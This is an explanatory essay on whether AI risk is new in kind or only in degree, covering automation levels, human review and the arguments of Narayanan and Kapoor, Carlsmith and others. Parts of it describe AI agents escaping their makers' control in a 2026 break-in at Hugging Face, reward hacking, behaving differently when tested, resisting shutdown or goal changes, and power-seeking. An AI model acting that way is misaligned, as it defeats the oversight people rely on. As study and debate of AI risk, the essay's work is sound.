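# Whether AI risk differs in kind or only in degree, and what changes when AI decisions take effect without human review

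## What the question means

People who study AI risk want to know what harm artificial intelligence (AI) systems could do, how likely that harm is and how bad it could get. They disagree about whether AI creates a new kind of danger or only produces more of the mistakes and abuses familiar from earlier machines and software. They also disagree about how much protection comes from having a person review an AI system's output before it takes effect.

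Suppose a program reads a benefit claim and recommends refusing it because the claimant has given two addresses. An official opens the file, sees that the claimant moved house last month, and pays. Now suppose the same program, working from the same data, refuses the claim itself. The claimant gets no money and has to find out why. The program makes the same mistake in both cases, but in the second no official corrects it before it affects the claimant.

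The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs a more cautious version of the first arrangement. New applicants for Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people on low incomes or out of work, can ask for an advance on their first payment. Since about 2022, according to Counsel, a magazine for barristers, the department has used a machine-learning model to score these requests for fraud risk. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public record from December 2025, high-risk requests go to an employee, who reads the file and approves or declines. The employee does not see the score or know that the model picked the file, and the department mixes in requests from a control group to guard against bias. The model therefore only selects files for review and does not recommend refusal. Claimants whom the model flags and an employee approves wait, at the median, one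 day longer for their money.

The model does raise false alarms, and under this arrangement the harm from each is roughly that extra day. DWP reported in its July 2025 fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), that the model flagged requests from some age groups more often than requests from claimants aged 35 to 44, and that those flags were correct less often. The department decided to retrain the model. Because an employee reviewed flagged requests, the flaw led to extra checks for people in those age groups rather than the wrongful refusals it would have caused if the model had refused requests on its own.

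The protection applies only to refusals, which a person must be involved in making. Requests that no fraud control flags are approved automatically, so wrong payments are often made without anyone reviewing them. DWP paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion.

British law also allows a computer to make a benefit decision if an official is responsible for its operation (*Use of computers*, Social Security Act 1998). Services Australia's *Social Security Guide* lists a similar provision in Australian law. Andrew Western, a minister at DWP, told Parliament in February 2026 that the department already uses automated decisions in some areas and that customers can ask for a person to review them (Parallel Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). That right is worth having, but it applies only after the decision. Human review, in the stricter sense that matters here, means that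 a person examines an output before it takes effect and has the power to reject it.

### Two meanings of "qualitative or quantitative"

People who disagree about the nature of the danger often ask whether AI risk is qualitative or quantitative. This can mean whether AI brings a new kind of danger or a larger amount of an old one. It can also mean whether to study a risk by describing it in scenarios and categories or by putting a probability on it.

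*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes quantitative and qualitative methods for studying AI risk. Quantitative work uses statistical models and subjective probabilities, but it is limited by a shortage of data about events that have never happened. Qualitative work uses scenarios, expert interviews and ethical deliberation. A good deal of AI risk research is qualitative, even when it is called modelling. For example, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) traces a path from a hazard (such as a model with knowledge of biological weapons) to an event (someone releases a pathogen) to a consequence (mass death), without trying to quantify the risk.

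The two meanings are independent. Someone can believe that AI brings a wholly new danger and still give it a probability of 10%, while someone else can consider chatbot errors completely ordinary and study them only through interviews. What follows is mainly about the nature of the danger. Whether anyone can estimate its size comes up later.

The word "risk" is also ambiguous. Kasirzadeh lists four uses: an unwanted event that may happen, the cause of such an event, its probability, and the expected loss, which is the probability multiplied by the size of the loss. In her example of expected loss, a language model that gives medical advice has a 1% chance of giving wrong advice, and the average liability claim is $500,000, so the expected loss is $5,000 per consultation. Someone who says that AI has doubled a risk must mean a probability or an expected loss, while someone who says that AI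 is a new risk means an event or a cause. Both statements could be true of the same system, so part of the disagreement over degree and kind is about the meaning of "risk". The rest is a factual disagreement about whether advanced AI adds a cause of harm that did not exist before.

### Three answers

On the Degree view, AI poses the familiar risks of error and misuse, increased by speed, scale and the habit of acting on outputs nobody has checked. The damage then depends mainly on what people connect a system to and what they let it do unsupervised.

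On the Kind view, advanced AI poses a danger that earlier technologies did not, chiefly that a capable system could pursue goals against its makers' wishes. Human review may not stop such a system.

On the Threshold view, a large enough change in speed or scale produces a different kind of risk. Ordinary errors may become this kind of risk once the people and institutions that used to correct them can no longer keep up.

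### Agents, misalignment and catastrophe

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, over many steps, toward a goal. It might search a company's files, write a program, run it, read the error message and try again. The goal can be just the task that a user typed in. Proponents of the Degree and Kind views disagree partly about whether some systems also have goals in a stronger sense.

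Misalignment is a system's pursuit of goals that its developers or users did not intend. The best-known illustration is a thought experiment, popularised by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which someone gives a superintelligent machine the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. The machine has no malice, but it kills people because they might switch it off, which would mean fewer paperclips, and because their bodies contain material it could use. Kasirzadeh explains that stories like this usually rest on two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that any level of intelligence can go with any final goal, so a very intelligent system need not have decent aims. The instrumental convergence thesis is that very different final goals tend to call for the same intermediate steps, such as staying switched on and gathering resources. Philosophers contest both theses.

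Chin distinguishes misalignment from plain error by whether the model is competent. Some hazards come from incompetence, when the model fails at something people want, and others come from competence, when it succeeds at something people do not want. A chatbot that invents a court case is an example of the first, and the paperclip machine is an example of the second. Misuse is also a hazard of competence, since a model that gives a criminal working malware has done what it was asked to do. Because misuse is an old danger, the distinction between incompetence and competence does not match the one between the Degree view and the Kind view.

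Chin defines catastrophic risk as the risk of widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption to the global social and political order. Existential risk is the subset that involves human extinction or a permanent decline in humanity's prospects. A pandemic that killed ten million people would be catastrophic but not existential. Kasirzadeh argues that an existential catastrophe, which most writers picture as one sudden event, could also result from smaller AI-driven disruptions that weaken institutions over years, until even a modest shock could make them collapse.

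### Execution by degrees

Most real systems fall somewhere between the two cases in the benefit office example, where either the official decides or the program does. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the American aviation regulator's design standard, defines automation as a device or system independently accomplishing a function that a human formerly carried out. The word "independently" can cover many levels of human involvement, and the standard way of dividing them up comes from underwater robotics.

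In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how people and computers could share control of remotely operated vehicles and their mechanical arms, and proposed ten levels of automation. Sheridan later explained in a textbook, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, that the levels were a response to the popular notion that a system was either automated or not. The experimental study *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) still describes the traditional approach as binary, with designers assigning each task either to the human or to the machine.

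The ten levels fall into groups, which are easiest to tell apart by considering what would happen if the person were away.

| Level | What the computer does | What happens if the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contributes nothing to the decision | Nothing |
| 2–4 | Offers options and, by level 4, singles one out | Nothing |
| 5 | Selects an action and carries it out if the person approves | Nothing |
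| 6 | Selects an action and carries it out unless the person stops it in time | The action goes ahead |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports what it did | The action has already happened |
| 8–9 | Acts, then reports only on request (8) or only when its own rules call for a report (9) | The action has happened, and the person may not know |
| 10 | Decides and acts without reference to the person | The same |

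The most important distinction here is between levels 5 and 6. "Advisory use" means levels up to 5, where nothing happens unless a person decides it should. "Automatic execution" means level 6 and above, where the output takes effect without a person approving it first, so it goes ahead if nobody responds.

Different things go wrong at different points on the scale. At level 5, the weak point is the human approval. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence, or to miss what the machine did not flag, and an official who clicks "approve" four hundred times a day may not really be reviewing the cases. DWP's decision to hide the risk score from its employees makes sense as a defence against accepting the machine's output too readily. At level 6, the veto is useful only if the person has enough time to use it. In a tightly coupled system, where one step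 triggers the next so quickly that there is little time to intervene, the veto may be useless. From level 7 upward, the amount of harm depends heavily on detection delay, the time between the first wrong action and the moment someone stops the system. A program that makes one wrong decision an hour and runs unnoticed for a day harms 24 people; at one a second, it harms 86,400. Correlated errors, which tend to occur together because they share a cause, can arise at any level. If forty councils use the same model to screen claims, a blind spot in the model affects all forty.

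Policy documents tend to reduce the scale to three phrases. With a human in the loop, the action waits for a person, as it does up to level 5. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it, as at level 6 and in the better-supervised cases of level 7. With a human out of the loop, nobody can step in. Specialists in human factors, who study how people work with machines, have used these terms more strictly. Kaber and Endsley, in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, count monitoring, and even accepting or rejecting a computer's actions, as out-of-the-loop work. By their standard, an official whom a ministry would describe as "in the loop" could be out of it, so the label is weak evidence of what the person does.

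Critics complained that the ten levels gave designers no guidance. Sheridan replies that they were never meant to, and he was surprised at how seriously people took them. The levels also don't measure the stakes of a decision. A thermostat operates near the top of the scale, but a level 4 system that recommends a missile launch would worry most people much more.

Another limit is that a single number describes the whole system at once. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. In the DWP case, software gathers the claim data and calculates the score, so the first two stages are almost fully automatic. An employee chooses the action for flagged requests,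 while software completes all four stages for requests that pass every control. Parasuraman and colleagues also stress that automation changes human work as well as replacing it, as happened at the department. It used to require every claimant to attend a face-to-face appointment before it paid an advance, whereas its employees now review the files that fraud controls send them.

A system's level depends heavily on the arrangement around the software. A chatbot that answers questions sits at about levels 2 to 4, because its text has no effect until someone acts on it. The same chatbot moves to level 7 if it is given the authority to issue refunds. A credit score is a product of the analysis stage and has no level of its own. It is advisory when a loan officer weighs it against the rest of the file, but it becomes an automatic refusal when software turns away every applicant below 600. A trading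 program usually works at level 7 or above, because it sends orders in fractions of a second, too fast for anyone to approve each one. The firm relies instead on staff who watch the totals and can shut the program down.

The coding agent, an AI agent that writes and runs software, is the hardest of the four to place because its level can change during a job. In a cautious setup, it asks before each command, which is level 5. A user who tires of the questions can often tell it to stop asking. It then works at level 7, where it edits files, installs packages and runs programs without asking, and reports afterwards.

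## The view that AI risk is ordinary error at greater speed and scale

People who hold the Degree view think the decision that matters is the user's choice to let a coding agent act without asking permission. They think the agent makes the same mistakes as before, but the mistakes now take effect without the user's approval. AI researchers made similar arguments long before such agents existed.

Between 2011 and 2013 Alexander Kruel emailed questions to AI researchers to find out how seriously academics took the risks. Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, saw no danger in clever AI and feared only "stupid AI that is so bad that it kills us by accident". He thought that if AI ever wiped out humanity, it would most likely be because people had relied too much on something too stupid for the job. Hector Levesque, a Canadian researcher who works on how computers can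 represent knowledge, replied that people should watch for risks with any technology and that AI was no different.

Bentley thought capable AI was remote, and wished the field were on track to build something as clever as a frog. But Levesque thought there was a good chance that a machine with human-level intelligence would soon far surpass people, since it could learn what they know faster than they did. He still thought AI was unlikely to cause human extinction. He considered climate change or a microbe much more likely to kill everyone, and thought a species that survived those would find AI comparatively easy to survive.

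Bentley's reason has dated badly because it depended on machines staying weak. Levesque's reason doesn't depend on that and hasn't dated, but it is a thin argument. The risk from AI could still be large even if other dangers are worse, and surviving a pandemic would do little to prepare us for a hostile machine. Jerry Kaplan, an entrepreneur who lectures at Stanford, ranks the dangers in much the same way in a 2026 interview with Yascha Mounk, *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*. He counts biological warfare and possibly nuclear war as real existential risks, and compares extinction by AI to an alien landing.

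Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, gave a fuller argument in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Ernie Davis*, recorded in 2019. He expected AI systems to do the wrong thing often, both inadvertently and because of bad design, and he wanted designers to assume, as other engineers do, that things will fail, and to build in safety features. He thought building cheap robots that could copy themselves would be foolish for the same reason that bringing rabbits to Australia was foolish. Such robots would need very little intelligence to become a nuisance. He didn't think that passing some set level of intelligence turns AI safety into "a qualitatively different problem".

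### Small mistakes, large totals

In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, Nicholas Carlini (2025) is much more worried than any of these people. He studies attacks on machine-learning systems and wrote the essay in the week between leaving Google and joining Anthropic. In 2019 he went to a dinner at OpenAI to argue that its caution about GPT-2, an early language model, was unreasonable. GPT-2 did turn out to be harmless, but he now thinks he was right for the wrong reason, because the model was just too incompetent to hurt anyone.

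His main concern is that language models could make an old crime much cheaper. A criminal who wants to send a convincing fake email from someone's boss has to spend hours or days researching the victim, which is worthwhile only for valuable targets. A language model could do the same research in minutes for a tiny fraction of the price, removing the expense that has protected most people.

Carlini makes a similar argument about honest mistakes. He argues that companies will give models work they can't do properly, because software costs less than employees and can run without rest. A person given a job beyond their ability will usually say so and then learn, but a model will attempt it anyway and give no warning that it is failing. He points out that landlords and employers already use models to screen applicants, and that rejected applicants have no way to find out why they were turned down.

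He isn't especially worried about a single failure that costs billions, since companies will presumably guard against that. But he finds it entirely plausible that AI errors could do a billion dollars of harm spread over a few hundred million people. Each would lose a few dollars, which is too little for most victims to complain about, let alone sue over, so the total could become very large before anyone had much reason to stop the errors.

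Carlini also shows that someone can hold the Degree view without thinking the danger is small. He puts human extinction on the same spectrum as phishing and bad tenant screening, and says people who fear extinction are mostly taking ordinary worries one step further. But his spectrum includes systems that eliminate humanity because people might interfere with their objective. Proponents of the Kind view say the new danger begins with such systems, and placing them on a spectrum doesn't show that the Kind view is wrong.

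### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the most developed version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They use "normal" to include technologies as important as electricity and the internet. They argue that AI will probably change society over decades, as those did, and that people can keep control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

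Part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case is that organisations adopt AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous. In earlier work they listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment. Most used simple statistical methods that were decades old. More complex models are harder to test, as the healthcare software company Epic found with a tool for predicting sepsis. One input was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is how doctors treat sepsis, so in testing the tool's predictions partly depended on doctors having already recognised the condition. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. Narayanan and Kapoor use this example to explain why adoption is slow, but the tool reached hospitals with the fault still in it, which is also a reason to be cautious about relying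 on slow adoption.

Narayanan and Kapoor also address the fear of losing control of AI, which they describe in two steps. Growing capability first gives AI systems more power, in this account, and that power then lets them escape human control. People who expect superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, tend to think that nobody can prevent the first step, so they try to ensure that powerful systems have the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent the first step by limiting what AI systems can access.

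People who hold this view think an overseer can control an AI system without being smarter than it. An auditor can test the system before release and periodically afterwards. Security staff can give it access only to the files and tools its task requires (the principle of least privilege). A circuit breaker can halt it when some measurement crosses a limit, and designers can make its actions reversible. A simpler, more reliable program can also monitor a more capable one.

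Human approval of every action, level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, has a very limited role in this plan. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that requiring such approval usually removes most of the benefit of automation, so either the reviewer starts approving actions without really checking them or the firm loses to a less careful competitor. This version of the Degree view therefore doesn't depend on human review working well.

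### The argument and its policies

These writers differ on many details, but the reasoning they broadly share has four steps:

1. AI systems have no aims of their own that matter.
2. An output does no harm until it leads to an action.
3. People decide which outputs become actions.
4. So the danger lies in what people delegate to AI systems, and in how fast the systems carry it out.

If this is right, governments should worry less about how capable a model is and more about where people use it. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay recommends resilience as the main strategy, meaning preparing to limit the damage when something goes wrong. In the phishing example, a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether it is for marketing or fraud, so training the model to refuse won't work well. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work whoever wrote the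 message. For biological weapons, the essay would put the defences where people buy and screen the materials.

Limits on delegation follow directly from step 4. They include least privilege and the circuit breakers that regulators imposed on trading after the 2010 Flash Crash. Narayanan and Kapoor also want systems tested in realistic conditions with the professionals who will use them, because exam scores reveal little about performance at work. Liability gives companies a reason to do all this, although they warn that the cause of a harm can be hard to establish and that the threat of lawsuits may discourage useful development. Liability would also do little about the harm Carlini describes, in which each victim loses only a few dollars, unless victims could sue as a group or a regulator acted for them.

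Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that some of these policies would be mistakes if the Kind view were correct. Open release of powerful models spreads defensive tools and keeps control from concentrating in a few companies, but it could also make an uncontrollable system impossible to recall. They therefore separate policies that help in either case, such as early-warning systems and whistleblower protection, from those that help only if AI is normal. They would pursue the second group cautiously and be ready to change course. They exclude military AI from their analysis, which is a large omission for anyone applying the argument to catastrophic risk.

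### How well the premises hold up

The Kind view denies the first premise. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a system like the paperclip machine would never get far enough to be dangerous. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they trusted it with anything important. Davis similarly thought that any machine with human-like intelligence would need common sense, which would be enough for it to see that turning the world into paperclips was pointless.

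A system that behaved well in trials and badly afterwards would get past this filter. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but they regard it as an engineering problem, since developers can inspect a model's internals and better AI helps them detect deception. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that we don't know whether the true risk is zero, but research could show whether it is. Similarly, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but it was either going to hit or not, and further measurements settled the matter. Their position is reasonable, but it makes the first premise an open question, and the argument needs that premise to be true.

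Davis said in 2019 that he would change his mind if there were evidence that some types of AI system inherently turn toward purposes of their own. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that models in a security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that their actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard method for training chatbots, argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores and will cheat to get them. He says that models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly when developers penalise the cheating. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* finds little evidence that the agents in the Hugging Face incident acted of their own volition, but adds that software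 can do terrible damage without volition.

The premise is easier to defend in a weaker form, namely that limits outside a system can contain it whatever its aims are. This is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's view. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they say that controlling AI without aligning it is possible and doesn't "even seem particularly hard". The weaker premise depends much more on the quality of the controls.

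The second premise is true but supports a weaker conclusion than it seems to, because the person who acts may be the reader. The guide mentions harm from chatbots that flatter their users, including what people call "AI psychosis", which it says surprised most observers. Those chatbots only produced text. How much harm text alone can do depends on how persuasive AI can become. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They give little weight to an experiment in which a model tried to persuade people to give a £20 bonus to charity, since people often give to charity anyway. By that standard, an AI that succeeded at fundraising wouldn't refute their prediction, but its success wouldn't be very reassuring.

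The third premise looks the weakest. Carlini expects companies to give AI work it can't do, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect the market to punish them for it. The record of self-driving cars favours the second prediction. Waymo was cautious and now leads on safety, while Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. But Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the market did not discipline social media companies in the same way. Everyone can tell whose car hit someone, but when a recommendation algorithm harms its users, even researchers can't agree on the cause, so the company faces few consequences for its carelessness. Tenant screening seems closer to social media than to cars in this respect.

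People may also find it hard to reverse a decision to delegate. Davis thought it fairly easy to build a machine that people can switch off, unless someone malicious has designed it to resist or switching it off would do too much harm, as it would if the machine ran the power grid. The second exception could become common as organisations come to depend on AI.

The Hugging Face break-in is harder to reconcile with the premise that people decide which outputs become actions, because OpenAI had tried to keep its models off the internet and they got there anyway. A defender of the premise can reply that OpenAI chose to run those models behind inadequate barriers, which was also a human decision. That is true, but the premise then means only that people could have prevented the action, which is a much weaker claim and gives no assurance that they will prevent others.

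### Whether future systems will resemble present ones

Critics often say that the Degree view fits today's AI but rests on an unstated assumption that future AI will be similar. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, describes the opposing expectation that within a few years AI will do most of the work of improving AI, that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human, and that those systems will transform the world very soon afterwards. The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks the whole dispute depends on whether AI will eventually cover the full range of human abilities, and has not yet heard a reason why it couldn't.

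Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they don't assume this. They expect AI to become far more advanced, and in their guide they tell readers not to find the argument more convincing because a new model disappoints them, or less convincing because one impresses them. They claim that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside it, in laws, budgets, access rights and the time that organisations take to change, so a system can't remove them by improving its own design. In a 2026 interview with Persuasion, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan still expected the transformation to take decades.

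Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, disputed a different part of the argument, Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI wouldn't meaningfully beat trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections. They had reasoned that much of what happens is irreducibly random and that people are already close to the limit. Alexander objected that human brains evolved on the savanna, where nothing selected for the best possible forecasting, so there was no reason to think people had reached any limit. The guide replies that he misunderstood the comparison, which was between AI and people who use computers, polls and AI itself. Narayanan and Kapoor think fairly simple tools capture nearly all the available benefit in forecasting. A forecasting tournament could settle this disagreement, unlike most of the debate.

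Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their reply about outside limits only goes so far. They don't try to predict what comes after the world they describe, just as nobody at the start of the Industrial Revolution could have planned for computers. They also concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if AI systems become able to improve themselves in a self-sustaining loop. In 2025 they thought the field was nowhere near that. AI as Normal Technology's *At a glance*, the index to their newsletter, lists an August 2026 article on two case studies in which AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research. This leaves the critics' case open, because that case is about what comes next.

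### The defence after the 2026 incidents

In September 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan published *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, their longest piece on safety since the original essay. It responds to the Hugging Face break-in and to other cases in which AI agents got out of their makers' control. They side mainly with security specialists, who blamed OpenAI for inadequate precautions, and say that known methods would have prevented the break-in. But they don't regard control as a solved problem. They want companies to be legally liable for what their agents do, and they call for research on controlling more capable agents, usable tools based on existing research, and changes inside companies so that staff use those tools.

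They also admit they were too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions, underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as hacking, and paid too little attention to harm that happens while a company is still developing and testing a model. The last mistake matters most for their argument. In the original essay, they expected testing to expose a badly behaved system before anyone gave it real power, but at OpenAI the harm happened during a test.

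Kapoor and Narayanan say their expectation of continuity has held up. The agents' misbehaviour became public while they were still bad at hiding it and far from able to do serious harm, and the reaction was fierce. On this account, society gets its warnings early and with little harm done. But clumsy agents are the ones that people catch, and proponents of the Kind view would also expect the first failures to be clumsy. The two sides disagree about whether companies will fix the problem while the failures are still easy to see, and the precautions at OpenAI in July 2026 were not encouraging.

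## The view that advanced AI brings a new kind of risk

After a plane crash, investigators work out what went wrong, the manufacturer changes the design, and the airline compensates the victims' families. People who hold the Kind view accept that the same steps will deal with most AI failures, but they doubt that these steps would deal with a very capable system that had the wrong goals. Such a system might work around the people trying to stop it, outmatch the people checking it, copy and improve itself, and do harm that leaves people no chance to try again.

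### Four differences from earlier technology

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) compares losing control of an AI agent with a nuclear meltdown. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't resist the clean-up crew, as an agent might if the crew stood between it and its goal. Carlsmith also imagines an AI system that runs an electrical grid and, because of a flaw in its objectives, sends power only to town A, and not to town B, during certain storms. This harms town B, but engineers can patch the system once they notice. Their job would be much harder if the system also broke into other computers for more processing power, or blocked their attempts to take it off the grid.

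Engineers can certify a bridge because they understand the physics and because the bridge behaves the same way whether or not anyone is inspecting it. Carlsmith doubts that inspectors could rely on either condition with an AI system much more capable than they are. He cites an experiment by the computer scientist Charles Ofria, who wanted to limit how fast simulated organisms replicated. After each mutation, Ofria's program measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment and deleted any mutant that replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to stop replicating during the test. Ofria then randomised the test's inputs to make the test harder to recognise, and the organisms evolved to speed up their replication only some of the time, so some of them still passed. Selection alone produced this behaviour in organisms with no plans or understanding. A capable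 AI system could deliberately behave differently during tests, in which case its developers would see no failures to learn from.

Carlsmith compares the worst AI failures to the escape of an engineered virus that could kill nearly everyone, leaving almost nobody to compensate or to fix the laboratory. A plane crash or rocket explosion does limited harm, and people can build a better plane or rocket afterward. He thinks a building that stored such a virus should be able to withstand a nuclear attack, which a bridge doesn't have to do.

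A carmaker can recall cars with a dangerous fault because it knows how many it sold and cars can't copy themselves. Software is easy to copy, so switching off one machine might achieve little. Bostrom (2012) points out in *The Superintelligent Will* that a program able to duplicate itself may have little reason to protect any one copy, as long as its goal survives in others. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio adds in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that people have never built a technology smarter than themselves that could create still smarter versions of itself. A patch that worked on one version might not work on the next.

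Most of these differences have precedents. Computer viruses copy themselves, chess programs have outplayed their programmers for decades, and a pathogen could do irreversible harm. Carlsmith accepts that pathogens and computer viruses are closer comparisons to AI than planes are, but says they lack the relevant intelligence and agency. The claim that AI risk is new therefore depends mainly on whether advanced systems would pursue goals against people's wishes.

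### The power-seeking argument

The argument starts from the two theses behind the paperclip story, orthogonality and instrumental convergence. Bostrom's case for orthogonality rests on his definition of intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. A system could use that skill even to count the grains of sand on Boracay. He thinks the thesis could be true even if there are moral facts that would motivate anyone who fully understood them, since a system might plan superbly without understanding those facts.

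The sand-counter also illustrates the second thesis. It has to keep running to finish its count, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off, even if it doesn't value its own survival. It also has a reason to stop its developers from changing its goal, because a version without that goal would stop counting. Bostrom allows for exceptions. For example, an agent might change its own goals to become a more trustworthy partner in a deal.

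Carlsmith turns this into a chain of six claims about the world by 2070, each of which assumes the ones before it:

1. People will be able to afford AI systems that beat the best humans at work that brings power, such as research, strategy or hacking, and that plan with a realistic grasp of what more power would let them do.
2. Companies and governments will badly want to build and use these systems.
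3. Making one that never grabs power against its designers' wishes will be much harder than making one that merely looks good enough to use.
4. Some of the systems in use will grab power and do more than a trillion dollars' worth of damage.
5. This will add up until nearly everyone has lost power for good.
6. That outcome will be an existential catastrophe.

Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, review the reasoning behind claims like these. Even a system that proves theorems could use money to hire research assistants or rent computers. It might gain power because it was far more capable than people, because it ran in huge numbers, or because people gave it power, as armies might with drones. It could then conflict with people over resources, or disempower them to stop them from interfering.

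Developers could produce such a system without meaning to. In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task, receives a reward signal, and changes in ways that earn it more reward. Developers can reward the wrong thing. For example, a system rewarded for points in a boat-racing game learned to circle and collect points instead of finishing the race. A system can also learn the wrong goal from sensible rewards. Bales and colleagues describe one that learned to collect shields while monsters were attacking it, and kept collecting them where there were no monsters.

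An OpenAI experiment cited by Carlsmith offers some evidence that training can produce the intermediate steps too. Two teams of simulated agents played hide and seek. OpenAI rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight, but they learned to take and lock away the ramps that the seekers could have used to reach them. The game was simple, though, and nobody was trying to discourage the agents from taking things.

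Companies have strong reasons not to release a dangerous system. Carlsmith notes that the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX cost the company an estimated $20 billion directly, and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. But he argues that nobody would buy an obviously unreliable system, so the dangerous ones would be those that behaved well enough to seem safe. Competition between companies, and between governments, would make them more tempting to use.

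### The case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, go much further in their 2025 book. According to Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics*, they think everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything remotely like current techniques.

*Against "If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies"*, a critical review, summarizes the book's core argument as the claim that when a system becomes smarter, it gains new options and early attempts to control it become less effective. The argument draws a comparison with evolution, which shaped people to have children, but people became smart enough to do otherwise, for instance by using contraception. Carlsmith uses the same comparison, but he also takes seriously the reply that developers can deliberately train a system not to seek power, which has no counterpart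 in human evolution.

The argument also relies on the claim that people won't get a second attempt. A comment on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* divides AI development into Before, when developers can observe failures and learn from them, and After, when "failure kills the observer". The commenter thinks gradual progress doesn't remove this gap, because at some point a safety method tested only on systems too weak to kill everyone has to work on a system that could.

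*Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* illustrates the difficulty with the Mars Observer, an $813 million probe that stopped communicating three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve during the eleven-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. The failure involved no deception, so this part of the argument doesn't depend on AI deceiving anyone. But the engineers survived and could build other probes. The example shows how easily a first attempt can fail, while the power-seeking argument is needed to explain why there might be no second attempt after a failure with AI.

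Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) consider the book the nearest thing to a standard case for AI doom, but complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that its claims can't be falsified. The division into Before and After gives them grounds for this, because if good behaviour by weak systems counts for nothing, no observation could refute the prediction in time. Gradual progress should count as some evidence, since a safety method that has worked on ten successive generations of AI is more likely to work on the eleventh than a method that people have tried only once.

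### From useful to catastrophic

The step that carries the most weight in the power-seeking argument is the one from "power would be useful to this system" to "this system would seek power at humanity's expense". Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that this step joins together three claims that need separate support:

- Power would help agents achieve many different goals.
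- Many intelligent agents would pursue it.
- They would pursue it to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity.

Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An AI system could likewise find power useful and still refuse to take it if doing so would cause terrible harm to others.

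Carlsmith anticipates the objection that people don't usually seek much power. He replies that few people try to start a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. But collecting the cheque harms nobody, so the example doesn't answer Thorstad, who accepts that people want money. Carlsmith argues more convincingly that people's restraint depends partly on laws and on living among others with roughly equal abilities. A very capable system might not face those limits.

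Critics also point out that countries with conflicting goals don't inevitably destroy each other. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to this objection, but reply that deterrence works between countries because each can hurt the other, which may not be true of people and a vastly more powerful AI system. They add that power-seeking by AI systems would be more likely to end in catastrophe if people treated them badly, for instance by constantly destroying them and replacing them with better models.

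A small flaw in a system's values wouldn't be enough to cause a catastrophe. Thorstad notes that a system would count as misaligned if it cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea. To cause a catastrophe, it would have to give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or value something else so highly that it outweighed that harm. He doubts anyone has shown that training will go so badly wrong.

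Thorstad illustrates his doubts with a story from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible and it gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad put the idea to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he admits was far from the best. The model rejected it and explained that the point of curing cancer was to save lives.

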